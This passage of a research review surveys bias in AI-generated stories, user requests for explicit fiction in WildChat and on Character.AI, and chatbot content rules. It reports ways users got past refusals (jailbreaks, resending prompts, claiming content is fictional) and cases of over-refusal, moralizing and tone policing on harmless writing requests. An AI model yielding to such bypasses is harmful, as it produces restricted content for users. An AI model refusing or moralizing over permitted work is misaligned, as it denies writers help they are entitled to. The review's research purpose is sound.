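The models differed widely. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine and 1.8% feminine, while OLMo 3 made 11.5% masculine and 3.2% feminine. Changing the temperature made little difference here, although a low temperature can in theory exaggerate a skew.

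About 1,300 people had earlier completed nearly the same sentence for the online magazine *The Pudding*, making 39.8% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine. They were given only the river version, for which the models made 2.8% of the animals feminine. A fair comparison therefore makes models about five times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, though Finkley and colleagues conclude that the difference is six times.

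Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral language can make bias worse. They suspect that developers trained models to avoid gender to prevent stereotyping, and that this removed most female characters but left many male ones. They did not test this explanation, but the figures show that a model can look fairly neutral overall and still almost never write a heroine.

Other prompts give different results. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, generated about 148,000 simple children's stories with five models. They counted gendered words and names, and subtracted the female share from the male share. GPT-4o's gap was 0.432 when the prompt gave no further details, which means about 72% of the gendered words were male and 28% were female. The gap fell to 0.283 when the prompt also asked for a personality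 trait or a type of ending. Traits that people associate with one gender shifted the balance toward characters of that gender. In Shieh and colleagues' stories, by contrast, women were slightly over-represented. A claim that models write more male characters should therefore specify the model and the prompt.

Fewer studies have examined age bias. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 on everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. In a third of the prompts they asked for a story for an older adult, in a third for a younger adult, and in a third simply for "a person".

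In the stories for "a person", the typical main character was 30. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, and 15 of the 198 were 60 or over. Gemini wrote all 15 of those stories. Most of the stories for "a person" didn't state an age, so a language model estimated it from details such as jobs and children. The typical age was also 30 in the stories that did state one.

The researchers checked the result with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. For each story about "a person", they calculated:

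lean = similarity to the stories for younger adults − similarity to the stories for older adults

The average was positive for 21 of the 22 subjects. Current politics was the exception.

Kumar, Yunusov and Emami (2024), in *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures*, had used a similar method on race, gender and sexual orientation. They compared older models' default texts with texts the same models wrote when told to take on a particular identity. The default texts, which included poems and blog posts as well as stories, were usually closest to those written as a white person, a man or a straight person, though Llama 2 was an exception on race.

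In the stories for older adults, a younger character helped the older one in about 55% of them, and someone of the same age helped in only 8%. Some of the help amounted to taking over, as in one story where a daughter decides to renovate her father's house for his own safety. The older characters solved the main problem in 46% of stories and the younger ones in 57%, but that difference could be due to chance.

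The Margaret of the title wants a new career "despite her age". The sentence praises her and would score well on a count of positive words, but the praise depends on the reader expecting older women to have given up. The researchers found this by reading the stories closely.

### Other countries and other languages

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The prompt asked for a "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on.

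The scenery changed from country to country, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but the plot stayed nearly the same. A character lives in or returns to a small town where people are losing touch with their traditions, organizes a festival or a similar event, and brings everyone together. Romance and serious conflict were rare.

Rettberg and Wigers consider this sameness a bias in its own right, separate from how a story portrays any group. It resembles a form of erasure that Corvi and colleagues define as language that flattens real differences between groups. But Rettberg and Wigers studied only one small model and one prompt. Hamilton and Mimno found equally repetitive stories when the prompt mentioned no country, so the sameness may have little to do with nationality.

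*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varied the language as well as the country. Three small open models wrote nearly 350,000 bedtime stories in eight languages. Each prompt described a parent's nationality, religion and social class, and referred to the child as a girl, a boy or simply a child. Another model then listed the settings, any cultural references and the adjectives used for the main character. Two annotators checked 800 of these lists, using translation tools where necessary, and judged that the stories at least partly supported 85.6% of the extracted details.

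The researchers used the same kind of log ratio as Muthukumarana and colleagues, along with a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how different two sets of adjectives are, whichever direction the difference takes:

divergence = ½ Σ b ln(b / m) + ½ Σ g ln(g / m)

Here b and g are an adjective's share of all adjectives in the boys' and girls' stories, m is the average of b and g, and Σ adds up the results for every adjective. For example, if the only adjectives are "brave" and "kind", and "brave" makes up 60% of the adjectives in the boys' stories and 40% in the girls', the divergence is about 0.02. The scale runs from 0, when every adjective has the same share in both sets of stories, to about 0.69, when the two sets have no adjectives in common.

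The two larger models used more words about warmth and relationships for girls than for boys in every language. Other patterns varied by language. Qwen 3 8B linked boys with intellect most strongly in Arabic and Russian, while Llama 3.1 8B linked them with agency most strongly in Japanese and Spanish. Llama's pattern in English differed greatly from its pattern in several other languages, so an English test would have poorly predicted the results in those languages. Qwen's patterns were much more consistent across languages.

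The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no lean toward either sex on the log ratio. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited vocabulary and generic stories rather than fairness. The Swahili results are also doubtful, because only 49.3% of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic check that they were in Swahili.

In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund examined Swedish and English narratives and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default in both languages.

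### Asking for a balanced cast

One remedy is to ask the model for more variety. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 25 groups of occupations, they asked for 24 very short stories about different professionals. The first prompt only said that each character should have an ethnicity and a gender. The second also asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both.

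The third prompt used the new method. The researchers showed the model the mix of characters it had produced for the first prompt and asked it to explain the imbalance. They then added the explanation to a new request for balance. They claim only that the explanation may improve the prompt, not that it gives the model's real reasons.

The target was half women and half men, with a quarter of the characters from each of four broad ethnic groups. To measure the distance from the target, they used:

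total variation distance = ½ Σ |observed share − target share|

Suppose 12 of the 24 characters are Asian, 6 European, 3 African and 3 Hispanic. Their shares differ from the 25% target by 25, 0, 12.5 and 12.5 percentage points, so the distance is 25%, meaning that 6 of the 24 characters would need to change group to meet the target.

Dimgba and colleagues report improvements of 2% to 20%, most clearly in ethnic balance. For GPT-4 Turbo, however, the distance fell only from 23.5% to 20.3%, a drop of less than one character in a batch of 24.

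The results for gender were mixed. The table shows the share of occupation groups in which exactly 12 of the 24 characters were women.

| Model | First prompt | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanation helped Claude, but the simple request worked better for Llama, and GPT-4 Turbo ended up less balanced than it began. Unlike the second prompt, the third also asked for equal numbers of women and men within each ethnic group, so some of the gains may come from a clearer request and not from the explanation.

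The method also needs a batch of stories and someone who knows which imbalance to look for. It mainly corrects how many characters come from each group, so stories with a balanced cast could still always show characters named Maria learning from characters named John.

### When is a difference a harm?

Muthukumarana and colleagues suggest that if a prompt says nothing about a child's interests, changing "daughter" to "son" should not systematically limit what the characters can do or be. One story about a kind girl limits nobody, so the harm would have to come from repetition. Their own evidence is incomplete by this standard, because more than 98% of the stories for both daughters and sons contained agency words. The girls' stories therefore had a different emphasis but did not lack initiative.

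Evidence of harm to readers is weaker still. Shieh and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which reminders of a stereotype lowered people's test performance, but they did not test how their stories affected readers. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results do not establish psychological harm to children.

Researchers also disagree about what a fair cast would look like. If 59% of the characters in a batch were white, Shieh and colleagues would call that almost exactly proportionate, because it matches the American census. Dimgba and colleagues, who set a target of 25%, would count white characters at more than twice that level. Either target is reasonable, but a figure for "bias" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

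Human authors have the same biases, as defenders of the models often point out. The problem is old in animal stories. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that female human characters became more common in children's books during the twentieth century, while female animals did not. But in the one direct comparison here, the models were considerably more skewed than the human volunteers, who were readers of one magazine and not a cross-section of the public. Sojib and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' descriptions of marginalized groups contained more racial stereotypes than people's did. A popular model also writes for far more readers than any one author, so its biases could spread further.

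People also don't always agree about bias. Kumar and colleagues asked three graduate students to choose the best of several very short stories that a model had written under different identities. The students agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and slightly less often for gender and sexual orientation. Muthukumarana and colleagues' reviewers agreed far more, probably because they answered narrower questions, such as which story showed more warmth. Researchers are likely to get more consistent answers about bias if they ask annotators about specific features.

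Developers often test for bias with short prompts, such as multiple-choice questions or unfinished sentences, instead of stories. These tests need few resources, but a model that scores very well on them may still write stereotyped stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lum and colleagues that compared standard bias tests with longer, realistic tasks, including bedtime stories, and found no significant correlation between the results.

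The most extreme figures are also the oldest, from stories that Shieh and colleagues collected in 2023. The 2026 studies used different prompts, so they can't show whether a current model would still make Juan the struggling student, but they do show that smaller and subtler biases remain in more recent models. Most of these biases are visible only across many stories, so an annotator who reads five stories, or a filter that scores stories one at a time, could easily miss the biases.

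## How do user instructions lead to harmful stories, and how often?

Most studies of bias used harmless story prompts written by researchers, but users ask for the stories they want to read. AI companies keep most user conversations private, so much of the public evidence about these requests comes from a single collection called WildChat.

### A million recorded conversations

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and share what they wrote. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the project gathered just over a million conversations in 68 languages. The researchers removed the names, phone numbers and other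 personal details that their software could find, and replaced each user's internet address with a code.

They then ran two moderation classifiers, Detoxify and one from OpenAI, on every message. These flag text that scores above a threshold for categories such as hate, sexual content or violence. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of the users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbots' replies, although the two often flagged different messages.

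OpenAI's classifier alone flagged 6.05% of the users' messages in WildChat and marked 88.5% of those as sexual. It flagged violence in 0.79% of messages and hate in 0.14%. The "toxic" messages are therefore usually sexual, and much less often insults or threats.

Prompts written for research are flagged far less often. Zhao and colleagues ran the same classifier on Alpaca, a set of instructions generated by a language model, and on Dolly, a set that people wrote for training. The classifier flagged 0.01% of Alpaca and almost nothing in Dolly. Someone who studied only collections like these would conclude that users hardly ever ask for anything objectionable.

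### Two counts of fiction

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for fiction in the 573,453 English conversations from WildChat's first release. They had a language model read the first three exchanges of each conversation and decide whether the user had asked for fiction, which they defined as anything imaginative, speculative or not grounded in real-world facts. The model labelled 195,271 conversations (34%) as fiction. Of these, about half were fan fiction, which borrows characters from existing books, games or shows, and 27% were sexually explicit.

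Their totals also show that most sexually explicit conversations in WildChat involve fiction. The model labelled 57,724 English conversations as explicit, and 52,231 of them, about 90%, were fiction. Only about 1.5% of the conversations that did not involve fiction were explicit.

Antoniak and Walsh also worked on *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, which used a later release of WildChat with 4.7 million conversations. This time the researchers counted individual prompts. They kept the 2.56 million English prompts of at least 20 words, and a language model identified 275,635 of these as requests for a story. A second model labelled 43.5% of the story prompts and 8.5% of all 2.56 million prompts as explicit, which are the figures given earlier.

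| | Unit counted | Share that was fiction | Share of the fiction that was explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | English conversations | 34% | 27% |
| *The Garden of Forking Prompts* | English prompts of 20 words or more | 10.8% | 43.5% |

Both studies draw on the same source, so they can't confirm each other as data from two different chatbots could. Their figures also differ widely, for several reasons.

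### Why the figures differ

The two studies differ most obviously in their definitions. Gupta and colleagues counted a question such as "What if Arya was a Lady?", about a character from *Game of Thrones*, as a request for fiction. The later study counted only requests for an actual story. It also classed prompts as explicit if they contained sexual content, fetish content or crude humour about the body, so a request for a story about a burping contest could qualify.

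The later release of WildChat also contains many prompts that appear to come from software using the free chatbot for language tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, especially from September 2024 onward. These prompts lower the share of fiction in the dataset even if people want as many stories as before.

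The measured rate also depends on whether a study counts conversations or prompts. If a user sends ten explicit prompts in one conversation, Gupta and colleagues count one explicit conversation, while the later study can count ten explicit prompts. Longer conversations are also more likely to contain something objectionable. The WildChat classifiers flagged about 10% of users' messages, but about 17% of the English conversations contained at least one flagged message or reply.

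Finally, the language models that did the labelling made mistakes. Both teams checked a sample by hand and reported precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly explicit, and recall, the share of truly explicit texts that the model catches. These give a rough correction:

corrected share = labelled share × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the misses. Gupta and colleagues' model had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.69 for explicit content, and the later study's had 0.90 and 0.97:

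27% × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 33%

43.5% × 0.90 / 0.97 ≈ 40%

With the corrected figures, the gap shrinks from about 16 percentage points to about 7. These figures are approximate because the teams checked only 300 conversations and 100 prompts. In the later study, people agreed with the story detector on only 78% of the prompts it picked, so the true share of story prompts may be nearer 8% than 10.8%.

### A few people make most of the requests

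Gupta and colleagues found that the busiest 2% of fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in WildChat fell from 34% to 7.1%.

A few heavy users can greatly inflate the share of requests that are explicit. Suppose 98 people each ask for one clean story, and two people each ask for 200 explicit ones. Then 400 of the 498 requests, about 80%, are explicit, although they come from 2% of the people. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this effect in fiction as a whole but not in explicit fiction, so the share of WildChat's users who ask for explicit stories is unclear.

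By Gupta and colleagues' measure, users with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated their opening prompts about 42% of the time on average, and the ten most prolific users did so 85% of the time. Some of these users may be dissatisfied with the stories they get, but Gupta and colleagues think many enjoy reading endless versions of the same story.

WildChat's users are unusual in other ways. Zhao and colleagues warn that an anonymous service may attract people who want to write things they wouldn't write on a site that requires registration. Links to the chatbots also circulated on Reddit, which probably brought in more people from some communities than from others. Gupta and colleagues add that a free chatbot without a login might appeal to people in countries where ChatGPT is banned.

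Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with 2024 conversations on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. Creative writing made up 3.5% of conversations among people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer, and 6.4% among those who used it on 26 days or more. Among WildChat's occasional users, the share was 21.6%, more than three times that of Copilot's most frequent users.

Copilot may be unusual in the opposite direction, since many people used it to look things up. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and found that creative role-play was very popular there. Demand for fiction evidently varies widely between services. Demand for explicit fiction is even harder to estimate, because recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use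 their chatbots don't mention erotic content, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

So 43.5% is a poor estimate for chatbot users in general, but it is useful to researchers who take story prompts from WildChat. A team that picked 100 of these prompts at random should expect about 40 explicit ones. Leaving out the prompts that WildChat labels toxic would still leave many explicit ones, because 28.5% of the story prompts labelled "non-toxic" were also explicit.

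### Asking for it directly

Users can get a violent or sexual story simply by asking for one, and they often ask in detail. The median opening prompt in Gupta and colleagues' fiction conversations was 103 words long. One user asked GPT-4 for a scene in which two characters from the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be sadistic, power-hungry and devoted to each other.

Even a request like this leaves many details open. The user didn't say where the scene took place or who else was there, so GPT-4 set it in a food court from the game and added the characters' friends. In the passage that Gupta and colleagues quote, the supposed villains mostly smirk and show off, so a request for cruelty can produce a fairly tame scene.

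Some people also use a request for fiction as cover for getting harmful information about the real world.

### Leaving the details to the model

A prompt that contains no harmful text can still lead to it, as the one about the travelling salesman did. Users routinely leave parts of a story for the model to invent. One person in WildChat wrote a 182-word plot about two strangers who travel back to 1994, including the name of the school and the purchase of a scarf, and ended with "Add some dialogues." GPT-3.5 returned a 679-word story and had to invent all the dialogue.

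Those lines were corny but harmless. With a different plot, the model might have filled the same gap with insults or given the foreign character broken English.

WildChat contains some indirect evidence that chatbots gave harmful replies to innocent messages. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbots' replies than of the users' messages. Since each message gets one reply, some of the flagged replies must have answered messages that were not flagged. Some of those messages may still not have been innocent, because a user might have typed "continue" after an earlier explicit request, or the classifiers might have missed a veiled one. The pattern reversed from June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update that OpenAI made to its models late that month.

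### Supplying an opening

Some users write the first part of a story and ask the model to continue it. The instruction may be as bland as "finish this scene" even though the user's text already contains abuse.

The most prolific fiction user in WildChat worked this way. Over several months, they started nearly the same video-game scene thousands of times, often pasting in a long dialogue that broke off mid-sentence. GPT-3.5 completed the sentence and continued the scene. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the user had planted a search for a phone, and GPT-3.5 had a character find one.

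Including a story opening is fairly common among people who revise their prompts. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, about 27% of the edits were to prompts that included one.

A model that picks up planted details will probably pick up the tone too, as Bhandari and Brennan's small models did with old folktales. A current chatbot might instead soften an abusive opening or refuse to continue it.

Openings written by users can also expose the people who rate the stories to harmful text, because annotators may need to read the opening to make sense of the continuation.

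### Giving the model a character to play

In role-play, the user and the model each take a part and write the story together. On Character.AI, a popular role-play service, users create characters for other people to chat with, and a language model writes the characters' lines. A creator must write a name and a greeting, and can add a description of the character's personality and history.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.76 million of these characters. They analysed two English samples in detail, one of 1,468 very popular characters and one of 1,000 chosen at random.

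| What the description set up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A relationship with unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| An obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

The column for popular characters better reflects what people encounter, because the typical character in that sample had exchanged nearly 29 million messages with users, compared with about 800 for the typical character in the random sample.

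The language was rarely graphic. Characters were more often violent toward the user than the reverse, and some descriptions treated this violence as an obstacle to romance. In one, an abusive character hates the user, who then finds a way to make him fall in love. That is closer to endorsing abuse than simply showing it, although a user can still change the direction of the story.

Most descriptions gave the character's gender, and 87% of those in the popular sample included at least one man. Fewer than a quarter gave an age, but about a fifth of those included a character between 13 and 17. The service was open to teenagers when the researchers collected the data, but in October 2025 the company announced that it would ban users under 18.

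Unlike a direct request, an assigned character may have been written by someone other than the user. The chat opens with a greeting written by the character's creator, so a user can start out as a kidnap victim before typing anything. A researcher who read only the user's messages might find the conversation innocent.

Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the service checks creators' text for particular words and blocks some slurs and profanity. But they also found a character described as a paedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it.

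These figures describe how creators wanted their characters to behave. The researchers didn't collect the conversations that followed, so the figures don't show whether characters described as violent acted that way, or whether any described as gentle turned nasty.

### Too much, and more often too little

To learn how the conversations went, Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities where people discuss Character.AI. A small group complained that characters kept steering the story toward romance or sex. One user, who wanted a character to fall in love gradually, was annoyed when she proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others were disturbed when characters flirted during role-play between parents and children, and one posted a screenshot of coercive sexual behaviour with a warning that it might be distressing.

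Some of these users, like annotators who rate stories for suspense, did not expect sexual content, but the users could at least stop reading or change the subject.

Nobody knows exactly why the characters behaved like this. One user guessed that the model had learned from fan fiction with doubtful consent. Others blamed the company, the person who created the character, or the person chatting with it. All three have some influence over the text, so it can be hard to tell whether a user asked for harmful content or got it without asking.

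The opposite complaint, that the characters were not sexual enough, was far more common. Many users blamed filters that the company had tightened over the previous few years. The filters could stop a reply halfway through, and some users said that even a kiss or a cuddle triggered them. One user said that, despite the filters, characters could still make degrading comments about people's gender or abilities.

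The posts can't show how often either problem occurred. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and satisfied users have less reason to post. The researchers set out to record the range of experiences, not to count them. The posts are also too old to reflect any changes made since the start of 2025.

### Revising the same prompt again and again

Users can also arrive at a harmful story gradually. Someone might begin with a quarrel between neighbours, make one of them crueller in the next version, then add a weapon. Each change is small, so no single step looks like a request for a violent story.

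*The Garden of Forking Prompts* is the most detailed study of how people revise story prompts. The researchers first looked for prompts that started out alike. They split the first 300 tokens of each prompt into overlapping runs of three and compared the runs:

similarity = number of runs in both prompts / number of runs in either prompt

If two prompts have 100 different runs between them and share 60, their similarity is 0.6. The researchers grouped prompts that scored at least 0.5. Within each group, they linked every prompt to the most similar earlier one to form a family tree of revisions. They found 24,291 trees. Half contained three prompts or fewer, but the largest contained 1,811.

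Users changed the plot most often, but they also frequently changed how characters looked and behaved. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier version was in a different conversation, because people tend to open a new chat for each attempt. A safety system that examines one conversation at a time would therefore miss most gradual changes.

Among trees with at least five prompts, from people who had made both explicit and other kinds, a person's explicit trees were on average 1.78 times as large as their others. The share of trees containing an explicit prompt rose from 42% among trees of five to nine prompts to 76% among trees of 50 or more.

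Some of that increase occurs because a larger tree, like a longer story, has more chances to include something explicit. The same effect could inflate the figure of 1.78 if a single explicit prompt made a whole tree count as explicit.

The researchers concluded that people kept rewriting explicit prompts because the subject interested them. Refusals could also have led people to rewrite, since the models refused about 23% of explicit prompts and only 1.9% of the others. But among trees without any refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large.

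The study is weaker evidence for gradual escalation. It shows that people return to explicit stories many times, but not how often a story that began innocently became explicit. The researchers found that 83.1% of the trees containing a jailbreak, an instruction meant to override a model's restrictions, had one in the first prompt. This suggests that many users who expect a refusal don't escalate gradually.

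After a refusal, 17% of the next prompts were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these repeated requests got past the refusal. The word-by-word choice that lets one prompt produce many different stories can evidently also produce a story after a refusal. However, the models in WildChat, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and o1-mini, are all now well behind the models that most people use.

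## What will current models write, and what do they refuse?

The refusal rates of WildChat's older models say little about what happens now, because developers have since rewritten their rules for fiction.

### Training a model to comply and to decline

The training that produces an instruction-tuned model also teaches it to refuse. Developers include examples that show the model declining a request. In a later stage, the model answers many requests, people or other models score the answers, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer can score lower for ignoring the user's instructions or for breaking a safety rule.

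These two aims conflict in fiction because a good story can contain text that a model should refuse to write anywhere else. For example, a convincing blackmail letter in a detective story would also work on a real victim. Other requests only look dangerous, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests models for over-refusal, which means declining or softening an acceptable request. One of its scenarios is set in a world where every dangerous act depends on magic. A question about suffocating someone in that world wouldn't help a real murderer, but it is worded like a question that would.

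Even a small rate of mistaken refusals matters when most requests are acceptable. Suppose a model receives 1,000 acceptable story prompts and 50 that it should decline. If it declines 5% of the acceptable prompts and 90% of the others, it makes 50 mistaken refusals and 45 correct ones.

Some researchers try to reduce these mistakes by changing the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) rewrote the model responses used in safety training, removing apologies and stock refusals and replacing any description of the requested act with a vague phrase such as "this kind of behavior".

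Training also leaves gaps between a company's rules and its models' behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's rules can be up to about three months ahead of its models, that no training covers every situation, and that a model can learn the right answer for the wrong reason. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole rulebook, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Those tests cover everything from honesty to tone, so they don't give a failure rate for fiction.

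### OpenAI's rules for fiction

The October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec sorts the limits described earlier into three categories. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited, and detailed instructions for causing harm are restricted. Sensitive content includes erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex. The exception for artistic contexts applies only to sensitive content.

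OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can relax it.

| Content | Rule | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Never | Nobody |
| Detailed instructions for causing harm | Never write new ones | Nobody |
| Hateful content about protected groups | Only to depict it for critical, analytical or educational purposes | Nobody |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Only in appropriate contexts | OpenAI |
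| Gratuitous insults and abuse | Not unless someone asks | Developers and users |
| Swearing | Avoid by default | Developers and users, even by implication |

In OpenAI's example of the last rule, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

The exception for art is hard to apply because OpenAI doesn't explain what would make a story artistic enough to include explicit detail. The steamy train story described earlier is presumably art of some kind, yet OpenAI's approved version leaves that detail out.

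Another exception covers text the user supplies. A model may translate, summarize or correct restricted or sensitive material, because the user already has it, but may not add more. A novelist could have an explicit chapter proofread, but this exception wouldn't cover writing the next one.

The newest edition dates from August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list its main changes, including clearer principles for how models relate to teenagers, and mention no change to the rule on erotica. A December 2025 update required models to refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17.

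The same notes record a switch in September 2025 to "safe completion", in which a model gives as much help as it safely can instead of only refusing. The reply to the train prompt follows this approach by openly declining the explicit version and then offering a tamer one.

### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI planned to loosen its rule on erotica with an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. According to TechSpot, Altman said the mode would offer erotica to verified adults without turning the chatbot into a porn generator, and the company expected to launch it in the first quarter of 2026.

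OpenAI twice delayed the launch of erotic chats in ChatGPT, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. When A Crítica published *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* on September 6, 2026, the project still had no launch date and the usual limits on erotica applied.

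### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution leaves more to the model's judgment. This allows for unusual stories that a list of categories would miss, but makes the result harder to predict.

Two products that run on the same model can have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as sharing one underlying model. Fable, the generally available version, has additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities (skills that can be used for harmless or harmful ends).

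xAI has a more permissive reputation. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with xAI's chatbot Grok, which it describes as famous for a "Spicy" mode and less strict guardrails. That is a broad description of a product, and it doesn't establish what Grok would do with a particular story prompt.

### Sexual role-play with four models

Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in April and May 2025. Lai wrote 20 role-play prompts, five at each of four levels from romantic to graphic, and scored the replies from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (direct or strongly implied sex). For comparison, Lai also asked eight questions about sexual health and ethics and four unrelated questions.

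Claude refused all 20 role-play prompts, including one about planning a romantic date. GPT-4o wrote romantic scenes but steered away from sex. Gemini wrote freely at the two milder levels, gave mixed results at the third and refused all five graphic prompts. DeepSeek was inconsistent and sometimes promised to keep things respectful before describing intimate touching.

The sixth prompt was only mildly suggestive. Claude scored 0 on it and GPT-4o scored 1, but Gemini and DeepSeek scored 4, so both wrote something more sexual than the prompt requested. A team collecting stories from all four models could get explicit content from two of them without asking for it.

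Five prompts per level are too few to estimate how often any model refuses. Most of the prompts asked the model to play the user's girlfriend, which is different from writing a love scene between two characters. When Claude refused, it offered to help with other creative writing. Lai's account of DeepSeek is also inconsistent, quoting both a flat refusal and a sensual scene as the reply to prompt 13. All four models are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before Anthropic published its constitution, so its refusals can't be used to test those rules.

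### Harmless stories that newer models refused

Newer models still make mistakes in the other direction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on interactive narratives, in which the audience influences the story. The tasks include writing dialogue, designing puzzles and building complete games.

Claude Fable 5 refused four of the 44 prompts in the benchmark's original text tasks, though the researchers considered those four harmless. One asked it to develop a partly written story, one asked for a system of game rules and two asked for puzzles. The safety filter labelled all four "violative cyber content", and did so again on several retries.

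None of the four refusals concerned sex or violence. A filter meant to block requests for hacking help probably flagged fictional systems and puzzles as real ones, although Koenitz and colleagues didn't establish the cause. OpenAI's image generator made a similar mistake when it refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

Some refused requests succeeded on a second attempt, and others after the researchers explained that the content was fictional. Someone who wants real instructions could give the same explanation just as easily.

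Some models also declined for reasons unrelated to safety. One had no information about the game, so it declined to explain a character's childhood fear of bananas rather than make something up. Koenitz and colleagues solved this by telling such models to act as narrative designers.

### Softening and moralizing

A model can also comply with a request but change the story. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 co-writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, combining four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with six subjects. Three subjects were dark or negative, such as a serial killer, and three were harmless, such as making breakfast.

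In each session, the researchers made predetermined requests designed to provoke unwanted behaviour. To test for moralizing, they asked for a hero who realizes that lying was the only way to save the day. To test for tone policing, in which a model softens strong language or negative feeling, they asked for a character's dialogue in slang. The three researchers then judged every session and used the majority judgment.

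Li, Qu and Chang found moralizing in six of the 24 sessions (25.0%) and tone policing in five (20.8%). Moralizing appeared in five of the 12 sessions on harmless subjects but only one of the 12 on dark ones. They suggest that the model wrote more briefly and cautiously about dark subjects, which left less room for moralizing.

This is weak evidence that models remove dark themes. A useful lie is a mild moral problem, and a request for slang doesn't test whether a model will describe a murder. The numbers are also very small, and the judges agreed only moderately about moralizing. The study does show that the model sometimes moralized without being asked, even when the subject was harmless.

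Softening is harder to study than refusal because the user may never see what the model left out. A fair test would compare stories from the same model with and without its safety training. The comparison of successive OLMo versions described earlier comes close, but it couldn't separate the effect of safety training from the effects of other changes between versions.

### Creative freedom and firm limits

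Writers have good reasons to want fewer restrictions. A novel about an abusive marriage needs a frightening abuser, and a model that keeps making him apologize weakens the book. Lai argues that inconsistent rules create unpredictable barriers for romance writers and sex educators. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), where it committed to letting people create "without arbitrary restrictions". It has also acknowledged that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode".

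*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which some writers felt that refusals limited their exploration, while others thought refusals made them examine their text and methods. Its own study of 22 writers found that their reactions to a chatbot that deliberately declined ordinary requests depended on the stage of writing, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. However, these refusals had nothing to do with dark themes, and choosing to face refusals is different from having a company impose them.

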